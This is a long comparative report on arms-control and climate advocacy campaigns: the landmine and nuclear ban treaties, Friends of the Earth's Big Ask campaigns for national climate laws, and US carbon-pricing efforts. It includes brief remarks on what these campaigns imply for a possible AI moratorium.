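In October 1992 the US Congress passed the first binding law, a one-year moratorium on exports of antipersonnel mines, as part of a defence bill. It later extended the moratorium several times. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representative Lane Evans of Illinois sponsored the measure. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, one of the ICBL's six founders, had worked with Leahy, who was already interested in artificial limbs for war victims. The ICBL itself can claim very little credit, because its founders launched it that same month. The foundation's good relationship with Leahy seems to have been enough to win a law that required nothing of the American military.

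Belgium went much further in March 1995, when it became the first country to ban the mines by statute, covering their use, production, stockpiling and trade. Senators from the Socialist and Green parties introduced the bill, and the Belgian branch of Handicap International campaigned for it. This founding member of the coalition, working in its own country under its own name, helped win nearly everything the coalition demanded.

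Austria passed a statute banning mines at the end of 1996. Italy, formerly one of the world's main exporters of mines, followed in October 1997 after a campaign that included some workers from a mine factory. Many other governments announced that they would stop exporting or using mines but did not legislate. Those announcements helped diplomatically, but a later minister could have reversed them with another announcement.

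Meanwhile the campaign's first attempt at an international ban failed. Governments were revising a UN convention on conventional weapons, and because they worked by consensus, any military power could block a ban. The talks ended in May 1996 with new restrictions on mines. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to meet in Ottawa that October. On the last day of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, which still had to be drafted.

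Axworthy's offer started the Ottawa process. Austria supplied a draft, and a core group of mostly small and medium-sized countries steered the meetings. Governments had to endorse the aim of a total ban to participate fully, so opponents could not join just to cause delay. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States came late, asked for an exception for Korea and other changes, and withdrew when it did not get them. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 December, and it came into force on 1 March 1999.

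Campaigners attended the Oslo negotiations as observers while national campaigns put pressure on governments at home. The Nobel committee gave the ICBL and Williams the 1997 Peace Prize for this work. Without the campaigners, the treaty would probably have looked different, since governments acting on their own had just agreed to restrictions rather than a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross helped by running its own campaign and publishing a 1996 study in which military experts found that antipersonnel mines had limited value in battle. Circumstances also favored a ban, since the Cold War was over, the mines cost a few dollars each, and no large industry depended on them. Early national bans helped too. Belgium and Austria had already given up the weapon, so a treaty would require nothing more of them and would hold other countries to the same rule.

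### What the treaty requires of legislatures

Members must immediately stop using, making and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, though many have obtained extensions. Article 9 also requires each government to take all appropriate legal and administrative measures, including criminal penalties, to prevent and punish banned activities by people or on territory under its control.

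Some parliaments acted fast. Canada passed its implementing Act in November 1997, before the signing ceremony, and Britain passed the Landmines Act in July 1998. Many others never did. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025) gives the position in June 2025, when the treaty had 164 members:

| What member states had reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They had adopted legislation to carry out Article 9 | 75 | 46% |
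| They considered their existing laws sufficient | 43 | 26% |
| Neither | 46 | 28% |

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) gave a later official count of 42 of 166 for the last group. The ICBL is stricter and wants every member to pass a new, separate law. According to its *Landmine Monitor 2025*, more than 50 members had failed to enact appropriate measures. The counts may differ because the official committee records what governments report about themselves.

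Several of the 42 are small island states where the lack of a statute probably does little harm. Barbados last sent in a report in 2003, and the Bahamas once replied that Article 9 was "not applicable". The gap is more serious in Bangladesh, which keeps 12,050 mines for training, and in Benin, Nigeria and Togo, where armed groups have recently used mines. A prosecutor there may have to rely on general laws about weapons or murder.

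The committee relies mainly on letters. In March 2025 it wrote to 43 governments to ask what they had done about Article 9, and by June it had recorded no changes. Fewer than half of the members that owed an annual report in 2025 sent one. Nobody can fine a country for failing to legislate, so in practice the work falls to the Monitor's researchers and any national campaigns that still exist.

Even so, the treaty changed what governments did with their weapons. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still held stocks past their deadlines, and Greece was 17 years late. Counting only statutes would understate the treaty's effect, because a government that has ratified it can order its army to destroy its mines without a criminal law aimed at private citizens. A moratorium on AI would mostly bind companies,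 so it would depend far more on statutes.

### The military powers outside

At the end of 2025, 31 states remained outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, both Koreas, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain and France had joined. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) lists 12 countries that produce antipersonnel mines or reserve the right to, all outside the treaty. It believes India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively producing or developing them.

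These holdout states matter because some of them lay mines. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, Myanmar's armed forces have used them every year since the Monitor's first report in 1999, and the country had 1,891 recorded casualties in 2025, the most of any country for the third year running. Worldwide, the Monitor recorded 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other unexploded weapons in 2025.

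Three countries joined the treaty in 2025 and 2026, fewer than the five that left. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon followed in 2026 during a conflict. The treaty came into force for Lebanon on 1 November 2026, according to *Lebanon joins the Ottawa Treaty* by Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International). Lebanon's decision is some evidence against the view that only safe countries give up mines.

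### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had risen significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his government would also prepare to leave, though he said the country faced no immediate military threat.

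The national parliaments then approved withdrawal by wide margins, including 107 to 0 in Lithuania and 157 to 18 in Finland. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calls the withdrawals a historic first. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce mines again.

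The military case for leaving was weaker than the votes suggest. *Landmine Monitor 2025* cites a Latvian army assessment from January 2024 that advised against leaving, and the army's commander said at the time that far more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to withdraw to defend itself. The Finnish forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. The campaign publishes the Monitor and had every reason to look for such statements, but the officers did make them, two of the three within about 15 months of the decision. Politicians may have wanted to show resolve or to act together with their neighbours. Governments can also hold information that generals do not discuss in public.

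The campaign opposed the withdrawals with a petition that drew more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern about landmines and cluster munitions. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and at least 22 member states also objected. None of the five governments changed course. Much of this pressure came from outside the five countries, but the decision lay with national parliaments whose voters were worried about Russia. In Finland, lawmakers and former officials had launched their own public initiative in 2024 to urge the government to leave the treaty.

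Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a member withdraw while it is fighting a war. Instead, it notified the UN on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Under a Ukrainian draft law, the suspension would last until the end of the war with Russia. The draft law relied on a rule in the law of treaties that lets a state suspend some obligations after a fundamental change of circumstances. The argument was that when Ukraine joined, it had assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that none of them would use force against it.

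The campaign's lawyers reject this. The Mine Ban Treaty applies "under any circumstances" and permits no reservations, so its members have agreed in advance to do without mines in wartime. The lawyers also argue that the changed-circumstances rule does not apply during armed conflict. Most observers outside Ukraine seem to find the lawyers' legal argument stronger. The treaty's members took the same view in December 2025, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that lodged formal objections.

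The ruling has had little visible effect. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch was still asking the treaty's members, in its *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting*, to press Ukraine to investigate reports of mine use and to stop any use, acquisition or production. That November, ABC News reported that Landmine Monitor had found Ukraine using the mines.

After Lebanon joined and five countries left, the treaty had 162 members in November 2026. It no longer covered the whole European Union, where 22 of 27 states now belong. No sixth country had left by then, so talk of collapse would be premature. All five countries that left are in or near Russia's neighbourhood, and Russia, which has not joined the treaty, uses landmines on a large scale. The five governments had attended the treaty's meetings, voted for the annual UN resolution supporting it and condemned Russian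 mines in Ukraine. They dropped the ban only when they thought it might become a burden, and parliaments that had approved it needed just months to undo it.

### ICAN and a ban without the nuclear powers

ICAN began in Australia in 2007, when members of an international doctors' movement against nuclear war set out to repeat what the landmine campaign had done. It has a small staff in Geneva and several hundred partner organisations in about a hundred countries. The partners keep their own names and money, and they lobby their own governments. The Geneva office supplies a common demand, research and a presence at UN meetings. ICAN is still a coalition, but it has a stronger central office than the ICBL had before 1997.

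At its launch, ICAN called for a comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Convention that would include the nuclear-armed states. It switched to the landmine model only in the early 2010s, asking countries without nuclear weapons to ban them first, whether or not the nuclear-armed states joined. Austria, Mexico and several other governments took up the idea, and the UN General Assembly opened negotiations in 2017. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstaining. The treaty bars its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting anyone station them on their territory. It came into force in January 2021.

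The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and it attended the talks because of a national campaign. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, an ICAN partner, had helped collect about 45,000 signatures for a ban, enough to force a parliamentary debate. Parliament then pressed a reluctant government to attend. The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the talks, and its delegation said it could not reconcile the text with its duties to the alliance. In the terms of the ladder, PAX had won a resolution, which brought Dutch diplomats to the talks but did not decide how they would vote.

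ICAN also runs an appeal that city councils can endorse and a pledge for individual members of parliament, who promise to work to get their country to sign the treaty. Washington, Los Angeles, Paris and Berlin have backed the appeal, but none of their national governments has signed the treaty. New Zealand's peace groups had used councils in a similar way before the 1987 Act, but they were lobbying a party that wanted the policy and was expected to govern next. No party with a realistic chance of governing the United States or France has promised to give up nuclear weapons.

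By December 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined the nuclear ban treaty, according to a statement by ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). More than 70 of these are full members. The rest have signed but not ratified, so the treaty's main obligations don't apply to them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has signed or ratified the treaty, nor has any current NATO member. The members began their first review conference in New York on 30 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the remaining countries to ratify, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. The conference agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up a trust fund for them, according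 to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

The nuclear ban treaty has produced some binding national law because, like the landmine treaty, it requires members to legislate. Ireland passed a Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2019, before it ratified the treaty. But Ireland had no nuclear weapons and no plans to acquire any, so the Act eliminated no warheads. The same is true of every other member today. The landmine treaty did better at eliminating weapons because dozens of countries that owned mines joined and were willing to destroy them.

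The weapons' military importance explains the difference between the two campaigns' results better than organisation does. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons copied the structure of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, worked with the same kind of friendly governments and probably had a more professional staff. But generals could do without antipersonnel mines, whereas nuclear weapons are central to the defence plans of the countries that have them and of about thirty allies that rely on American protection.

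### The case for stigma and finance

ICAN's supporters do not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon, but they argue that a ban can still influence them indirectly. In their view, once most countries have declared a weapon illegal, owning it becomes embarrassing, allies grow reluctant to host it, and banks and pension funds stop investing in the companies that make it. These pressures build until some government decides the weapon is no longer worth keeping. The 2026 review conference adopted this approach when it pledged to challenge the "dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence".

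Landmines offer the best evidence for the argument. In *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Norwegian People's Aid told the treaty's members that its stigma against landmines reaches far beyond the membership. American policy moved in that direction. The United States kept its export moratorium for 32 years without joining the treaty, and in June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to export the mines or help anyone else use them outside the Korean peninsula. That promise is hard to explain by military need alone.

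On 20 November 2024, the same administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. The stigma had restrained the United States for three decades in which giving up exports required little sacrifice, but it did not prevent these transfers once a friendly army was losing ground to an invader. The export moratorium dates from 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have started it, though it may have helped to keep it going.

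The United States did not join the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop. Campaigners had spent years persuading investors to exclude such firms. Textron attributed the decision to falling orders and the difficulty of getting official approval for sales abroad. Political disapproval contributed to that difficulty, so supporters of the stigma argument can reasonably cite the case, but it does not show how much investors influenced the decision.

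For nuclear weapons, the clearest financial example is ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund. In January 2018, six months after the UN vote, it said it would sell its holdings in companies that help make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and internationally. Other funds have adopted similar rules, though some, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had excluded nuclear weapons producers years before the treaty.

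So far there is little evidence that any of this has affected the weapons themselves. By ICAN's own estimate, the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, roughly a tenth more than the year before. The companies involved are mostly large defence contractors that sell mainly to governments on long-term orders, and when one fund sells its shares, another investor can buy them. Divestment might raise their costs a little, but it would probably work better against a business that depends on private investors and has many other ways to make money.

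## Friends of the Earth's campaign for national climate laws in Europe

Friends of the Earth is a federation of national environmental groups, some with many local groups of their own, whereas the landmine and nuclear campaigns were coalitions of independent organisations. In May 2005 its group for England and Wales launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would force the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. By then sister groups across Europe had taken up the same demand, with very mixed results. The federation and the demand were much the same in each country, so most of the difference in results must have come from something else.

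### A bill from the London office

The fullest account of the British campaign is *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Neil Carter, a political scientist, and Mike Childs, one of the campaign's organisers. Childs's role makes the paper well informed about decisions inside the office but hardly neutral about how much those decisions mattered.

The idea came up in late 2004, in a stairwell conversation between two staff members, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams. The Labour government had promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent between 1990 and 2010, but emissions had stopped falling. Worthington thought a single distant target was a bad way to make policy, because a government could hit it once and then let emissions rise again. She wanted a series of carbon budgets up to 2050, each capping total emissions over five years.

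In public, the campaign made a simpler demand, that emissions fall by at least 3 per cent every year. In early 2005 Williams wrote a two-page draft bill that included annual reports to Parliament and pay cuts for ministers if they repeatedly missed the target. Williams deliberately left open how the government should reduce emissions. The campaigners also avoided rejecting nuclear power, because a row about it could have distracted from the bill.

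WWF and the bird charity RSPB preferred to wait and see, and Greenpeace rejected the idea, though it later changed its position. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to free staff. It was a large organisation for this field. lgonza, co-author of a 2026 comparison of the Big Ask with ControlAI's campaign, puts its staff at roughly 120 to 150.

### Postcards and signatures

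The national staff dealt with Parliament, where they found a senior backbencher from each of the three main parties to introduce the draft bill in April 2005. They also built relationships with people close to the party leaders and recruited Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, who fronted the launch and drew in younger supporters.

The local groups put constituents in touch with their MPs. The number of groups grew from about 185 to around 224 during the campaign. The Sheffield group ran stalls, wrote to and visited local MPs, and collected hundreds of signatures at rock concerts, according to Sheffield Friends of the Earth's *Climate change bill victory* (2008). The campaign asked each MP to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition with no legal effect. Organisers found that about 200 postcards were usually enough to get an MP's signature, so the groups spread their work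 across constituencies to get a large batch to as many MPs as possible.

More than 200 MPs had signed the motion by July 2005, about 300 by May 2006 and 412 by that November. The 412 made up 64 per cent of the House of Commons and included a majority of MPs in every party. It was the fifth-highest total for any such motion since 1939. In the autumn of 2006, constituents lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs in person.

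By the end of the campaign, nearly 200,000 people had contacted their MP, or about 310 per seat. Most sent a postcard, which takes about a minute, though the total is sometimes described as 200,000 letters. The postcards still worked, perhaps because MPs could see that somebody in the constituency had gone out and collected them.

Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition launched in September 2005, also helped. Its more than 100 members included environmental, development and faith groups and trade unions. It organised an event where constituents lobbied 70 MPs and, in November 2006, a rally of over 25,000 people in Trafalgar Square. Shortly afterwards, the government formally added a climate bill to its legislative programme. But the coalition's relationship with Friends of the Earth was awkward, because Friends of the Earth guarded the Big Ask as its own idea and coalition members disagreed about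 whether to support it.

The central staff decided what to ask for, and local people worked out how to get their own MP to agree. This division of labour is close to the one Wong found in the most successful human rights organisations. But some in Friends of the Earth felt that it had used activists as "foot-soldiers" who did little except lobby, and later campaigns gave them more to do.

### The parties compete

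The signatures alone did not persuade the government. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, rejected the need for a new law when the campaign began. A year later, 300 MPs had signed, but ministers still had no plan for such a law.

In December 2005 David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives and made the environment central to his effort to soften the party's image. Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor, hoped to be the next prime minister and needed to respond. That month he invited environmental groups to Downing Street and advised them to mobilise the public, which would make it politically easier for the government to act.

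On 1 September 2006 Cameron appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth, Tony Juniper, to call for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. David Miliband, Beckett's successor, had been unenthusiastic about legislation and had suggested personal carbon budgets instead. He now said privately that Labour could not "be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks of Cameron's announcement he told Parliament that there would be a law.

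The evidence that the campaign influenced the government is unusually good. Miliband asked his adviser for a brief specifically on the Friends of the Earth proposal, hired Worthington to help draft the government's bill, and credited the organisation in public. Public alarm about climate change was rising anyway, and Labour would probably have acted in 2006 even without the campaign, but it might well have chosen something other than binding carbon budgets.

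It is harder to say whether the campaign's staff or its local groups deserve more credit. The government acted soon after Cameron endorsed the bill, which suggests that the staff's lobbying of people close to him mattered. But 380 MPs had already signed by then, so Cameron was endorsing a bill that many of his own MPs supported. Few party leaders would risk endorsing an outsider's two-page draft without that support.

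The government published its own draft in March 2007, with a target of a 60 per cent cut in emissions by 2050. Campaigners wanted 80 per cent, the inclusion of aviation and shipping, and annual targets. More than 80 Labour MPs called for the first two in June 2008, the government's new advisory committee recommended them, and ministers conceded both that October. They never accepted annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because one cold winter could make the government miss one. Worthington, by then working for the government, thought the demand a distraction. The Act left out this headline demand of the campaign and contained something much closer to her original idea. MPs passed it by 463 votes to 3.

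### What the Act requires

The Climate Change Act is a framework law, which sets targets and planning duties and leaves the actual measures for later. *Taking stock of Climate Change Acts in Europe* (Nash and Steurer, 2019) describes its main duties. The government must set five-year carbon budgets and then publish a plan for meeting each one. The first three budgets were due in 2009, and each later budget must be set eleven and a half years before its period starts. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the budgets and reports on progress. Ministers can change the long-term target only for listed reasons, such as significant developments in the science or in international law. Parliament has since raised that target from an 80 per cent cut to net zero, at which the country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits.

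The Act does not include the proposed cuts to ministers' pay or any other penalty for missing a carbon budget. A minister who misses one answers mainly to Parliament.

The Act places all these duties on the government and does not itself require any company to cut its emissions. Some energy companies had joined environmental groups in asking for annual targets, which they thought would make investment safer. Carter and Childs argue that the bill was attractive partly because it imposed no immediate costs on individuals. An AI moratorium would be harder for legislators to accept, because developers would have to stop work as soon as it took effect.

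### The pledges to repeal it

The Act has outlasted several changes of government. In 2011, ministers hesitated over the fourth carbon budget and agreed to it only on the condition that it be reviewed in 2014. They kept it after the review. The main parties no longer agree on the Act.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next general election. Ward (2025) disputed her case for repeal in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Self (2026) reports in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR* that on 27 November 2026 she announced that all Conservative candidates, including sitting MPs, must sign a "covenant" committing them to repeal or be barred from standing for the party. Badenoch called the Act Labour's, although Cameron had demanded a climate change act before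 Labour agreed to one.

The covenant also makes the Big Ask's method harder to repeat. In 2006, a Conservative MP who received 200 postcards could sign a motion without annoying anyone, but one elected under the covenant would have to break a written promise to the party to do so.

Reform UK is hostile too. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes it as a major force in British politics that has pushed policies against net zero. In *Our Pledges To You*, the party plans to scrap the carbon costs on energy bills in its first 100 days in government.

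The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but an ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal it. It is on the same top rung of the ladder as New Zealand's nuclear-free law but is much less secure. After 2008, some Friends of the Earth staff wanted to keep working on the Act's implementation, but colleagues whose own campaigns had been short of money and people wanted their turn. The organisation dropped the Big Ask name and moved on to campaigns on rainforests, the food chain and later bees.

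### The same demand in other countries

Yorke launched the European campaign in Brussels on 27 February 2008. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Friends of the Earth launches Big Ask climate campaign across Europe* lists groups in Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, Scotland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The campaign covered 16 states, because Scotland has its own group but is part of the UK. Each group asked its government for legally binding annual cuts, and together they asked the European Union to penalise member states that fell short.

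Carter and Childs write that groups in seven countries began lobbying for a law, so some of the other groups in the campaign may have done little beyond the launch. National groups also adapted the campaign. Friends of the Earth Ireland was already running its own, Act for Climate, as its *'Big Ask' Climate Campaign Launches Across Europe* mentions. The Danish group, NOAH, wanted a law that would make the country fossil-free by 2032 without nuclear power or carbon capture, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *Strongest climate law in Europe*. The British campaigners had carefully avoided the argument over those technologies.

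After Miliband became foreign secretary, the British Foreign Office gave the groups some unusual help. In 2009 and 2010, it held joint seminars on the Act with Friends of the Earth in nine European capitals, typically for 60 to 80 ministers, officials, executives and journalists. Frank Bold's *The Big Ask Campaign* describes how lawyers helped the Czech, Slovenian and Danish groups draft bills.

Seven of the 16 states passed these laws:

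| Country | First framework law | Targets in that law | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2008 | 80% cut by 2050, an interim target for 2020 and five-year carbon budgets | Target raised to net zero by 2050 |
| Austria | 2011 | Limits for each sector up to 2020 | Amended several times |
| Denmark | 2014 | None; a "low emissions society" by 2050 | New law in 2020: 70% cut by 2030 |
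| Finland | 2015 | At least 80% cut by 2050 | New law in 2022: carbon neutral by 2035 |
| Ireland | 2015 | None | New law in 2021: 51% cut by 2030, carbon budgets, climate neutral by 2050 |
| Sweden | 2017 | None; a separate policy document sets zero net emissions by 2045 | |
| Hungary | 2020 | Net zero by 2050 and a weak target for 2030 | |

Scotland's devolved parliament passed its own Act in 2009. Germanwatch's *Climate Laws in Europe* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Latvia among the other countries with a net-zero date in law. It does not list Belgium, the Czech Republic, Italy, Malta or Slovenia, so at least two of the groups that had drafted a bill with lawyers had not yet won a comparable law.

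A target in a policy document is much weaker than one in a statute. Denmark's government aimed to cut emissions by 40 per cent by 2020, but this target was not in the 2014 law and lapsed when a new government took office in 2015. Nash and Steurer conclude that even the better laws lack a full set of short-term and long-term targets backed by sanctions.

### Finland's volunteers

The Finnish campaign came closest to repeating the British result. It began in 2008 with snowman rallies in 22 towns. After the April 2011 election, six parties formed a coalition government and agreed to prepare a climate law. The new environment minister was a Green. Friends of the Earth Europe reported that three of the coalition parties, the Greens, the Left Alliance and the Social Democrats, had called the law one of the most important bills of the coming term.

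The campaign then wrote a model bill and presented it to the minister in front of parliament. Ministry experts praised the bill's quality, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *Finnish line in sight for climate law*. Parliament passed the government's version in 2015, a week before it dissolved for an election.

Friends of the Earth Europe's *Huge new climate law passes in Finland* quotes a vice-chair of the Finnish group as saying that the campaigners, most of them volunteers, had "made the law passed today possible". She had a motive to credit the campaign, but the coalition's promise and the ministry's interest in the model bill support at least part of her claim. The campaign did not win the 40 per cent cut by 2020, the 95 per cent cut by 2050 or the binding carbon budgets it had also asked for.

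A new Finnish Act in 2022 made carbon neutrality by 2035 a legal goal, according to the University of Eastern Finland. Parliament has since weakened the Act slightly. A 2024 amendment removed municipalities' duty to produce climate plans, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *Climate Change Act*.

### Weak laws first in Denmark and Ireland

The Danish campaign also began well. Melgaard and Bendsen (2019) recall in *En dansk klimalov* that NOAH collected over 10,000 signatures in 2010 and that the opposition parties took up its demand. Those parties won the September 2011 election and promised a law inspired by the British and Scottish ones, but the finance and justice ministries fought it. The 2014 law was little more than a page long and mainly created an advisory climate council. A NOAH campaigner compared it to "a fish with a head and a tail and very little in between" in Friends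 of the Earth Europe's *Mixed results for climate laws in Scandinavia*.

Friends of the Earth Ireland launched its campaign in April 2007, and the law that passed more than eight years later had no binding targets. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila (2018), in *Who got their way?*, found that the law reflected the preferences of farming organisations and the governing parties, while the coalition for stronger regulation largely failed. In *Landmark climate law increases transparency, expert advice and parliamentary accountability*, Friends of the Earth Ireland still welcomed the law as a landmark for its planning and reporting duties.

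Both countries later passed much stronger laws. Melgaard and Bendsen describe the background to Denmark's law as the record summer of 2018, the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion and a new green student movement. In January 2019 a citizens' proposal for a climate law gathered, in record time, the 50,000 signatures needed for a parliamentary debate. Climate was a leading issue in that year's election, and the new government's Act of 2020 required a 70 per cent cut in emissions by 2030. Nash and Steurer (2022), in *From symbolism to substance*, point out that new governments proposed both Danish laws after elections. The difference was that the subject had become more politicised by the time of the second law.

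Ireland passed its second climate law in 2021, a year after the Green Party joined the government. Campaigners again brought constituents to legislators. One day in December 2020, 1,000 people met 90 members of the Irish parliament online to discuss the bill, according to *Stop Climate Chaos coalition*, an entry in Lobbying.ie, the official register of lobbying. Friends of the Earth Ireland maintains in *Looking back the people powered campaign that got us the climate law* that the Act contains all the core elements it had campaigned for since 2007. Supporters saw ten climate bills introduced during the campaign. By 2026, according to its *Five Years On*, the group was asking people to defend the law.

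The early Danish and Irish campaigns may have helped by making a climate law a familiar demand with a known design. But the same groups had been asking for climate laws for years, and they got strong ones only after a much larger wave of protest that they had not organised.

### Hungary's 324 votes

In 2009 the Hungarian parliament voted 324 to 1 for a resolution setting out the contents of a climate law. Friends of the Earth Europe reported that its Hungarian group had held local actions and meetings around the country with regional partners, and that 82 MPs, 180 organisations and more than 10,000 people had signed the group's petition.

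The bill reached parliament in February 2010, near the end of the term, and all three major parties called for its adoption unchanged. Two Socialist MPs then submitted amendments that they admitted were meant to make the debate run out of time. According to Friends of the Earth Europe, industries covered by the European emissions trading system had backed the amendments. Carter and Childs give a slightly different account, in which the Socialist government pulled the bill under pressure from the fossil fuel lobby. The bill lapsed, and the right-wing Fidesz party, which won the April election, had no interest in reviving it.

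Hungary passed a climate act in 2020, but the legal scholar Katalin Sulyok called it a "paper tiger" in Drilled's *Hungarian Court*. The act's 2030 target was a 40 per cent cut in emissions from a baseline that included Communist-era heavy industry, and the government announced in 2023 that it had already met the target.

### What separated the strong laws from the weak ones

Carter and Childs give three reasons why the campaign struggled outside Britain. The sister groups were smaller and poorer, many countries elect legislators from party lists, and the financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda from 2008.

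The size of the group matters less than one might expect. Finland's campaign relied mostly on volunteers and still got the same 80 per cent target into law as the British one. Money and staff would surely have helped elsewhere, but the Danish and Hungarian groups had already won promises from the parties whose support they needed. They lost later, when ministries and industries pressed for changes to the text.

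Party lists weaken the postcard method because a legislator who owes a seat to the party has less reason to fear 200 constituents. Finland also uses lists, although voters there choose among the candidates on them, but its campaigners benefited from a formal agreement between coalition parties, which Britain did not have. Denmark's incoming government made a similar written promise. The electoral system seems to affect where a campaign should apply pressure more than whether it can win.

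A government willing to adopt the bill was necessary in every case, but not sufficient. Denmark had a willing government in 2011 and produced a one-page law. In Britain, Labour's opponents were demanding more than it had offered, so diluting the bill would have given them grounds to criticise the government. Danish ministers do not seem to have faced comparable pressure until 2019. Opposition to a climate law was also better organised outside Britain. Irish farmers and Hungarian industry had specific reasons to fear one, whereas British business was divided and partly in favour.

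The idea of a climate law spread from Britain more successfully than the contents of its 2008 Climate Change Act. Campaigners in Ireland and Finland drew on the Act early on, but domestic interests then removed its most ambitious parts from the national versions.

Some countries outside the Big Ask also passed climate laws, including Iceland in 2012, France in 2015 and Norway in 2017, none of which was on the campaign's 2008 launch list. By the summer of 2023, 22 of 33 European governments had some form of climate law, though fewer of these counted as framework laws (Evans, Kocher and colleagues, *The Landscape of National Climate Framework Laws in Europe*, 2023). The Grantham Research Institute's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024) counts nearly 60 framework laws worldwide. The Paris Agreement of 2015 and the EU's own climate law of 2021 gave governments reasons to legislate whether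 or not a local group was campaigning for a law. Friends of the Earth probably brought forward the laws in Britain and Finland by some years. Nobody ran a comparable campaign from a single central office in the other countries, so we can't tell whether lobbyists alone would have done better in Denmark or Hungary.

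## US climate groups: local chapters and the failed carbon price

Since 2007, American climate groups have tried three ways of winning a national law. Large environmental organisations and companies negotiated a bill among themselves and lobbied Congress for it. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate. Citizens' Climate Lobby trained volunteers in hundreds of chapters to ask their own representatives for a fee on carbon, but neither chamber has voted on any of its bills. The Sunrise Movement organised young people into local hubs to demand a Green New Deal. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, that met part of this demand. Three years later, Congress repealed many of the law's main provisions.

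### A bargain among insiders

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which went public in January 2007, brought together the heads of more than two dozen large companies and a handful of big environmental organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund. According to Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013), members paid $100,000 a year and their chief executives joined the negotiations. USCAP was formally a coalition, since each member kept its own name and money. But in practice it worked much like a centralized structure, because a few dozen leaders decided what to demand and took it to Congress.

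USCAP's members wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Congress had used a similar system against acid rain in 1990, with a Republican president's support, and it cost less than expected. USCAP's members hoped that companies would bring in Republican votes again, which they needed because many Democrats from coal and oil states were sure to vote no. Ending a Senate filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate, takes 60 of 100 votes. Earlier cap-and-trade bills had won 43 Senate votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008.

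USCAP published its plan in January 2009, the month Barack Obama became president. That June the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, one compromise after another failed, and no Republican would support any version. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

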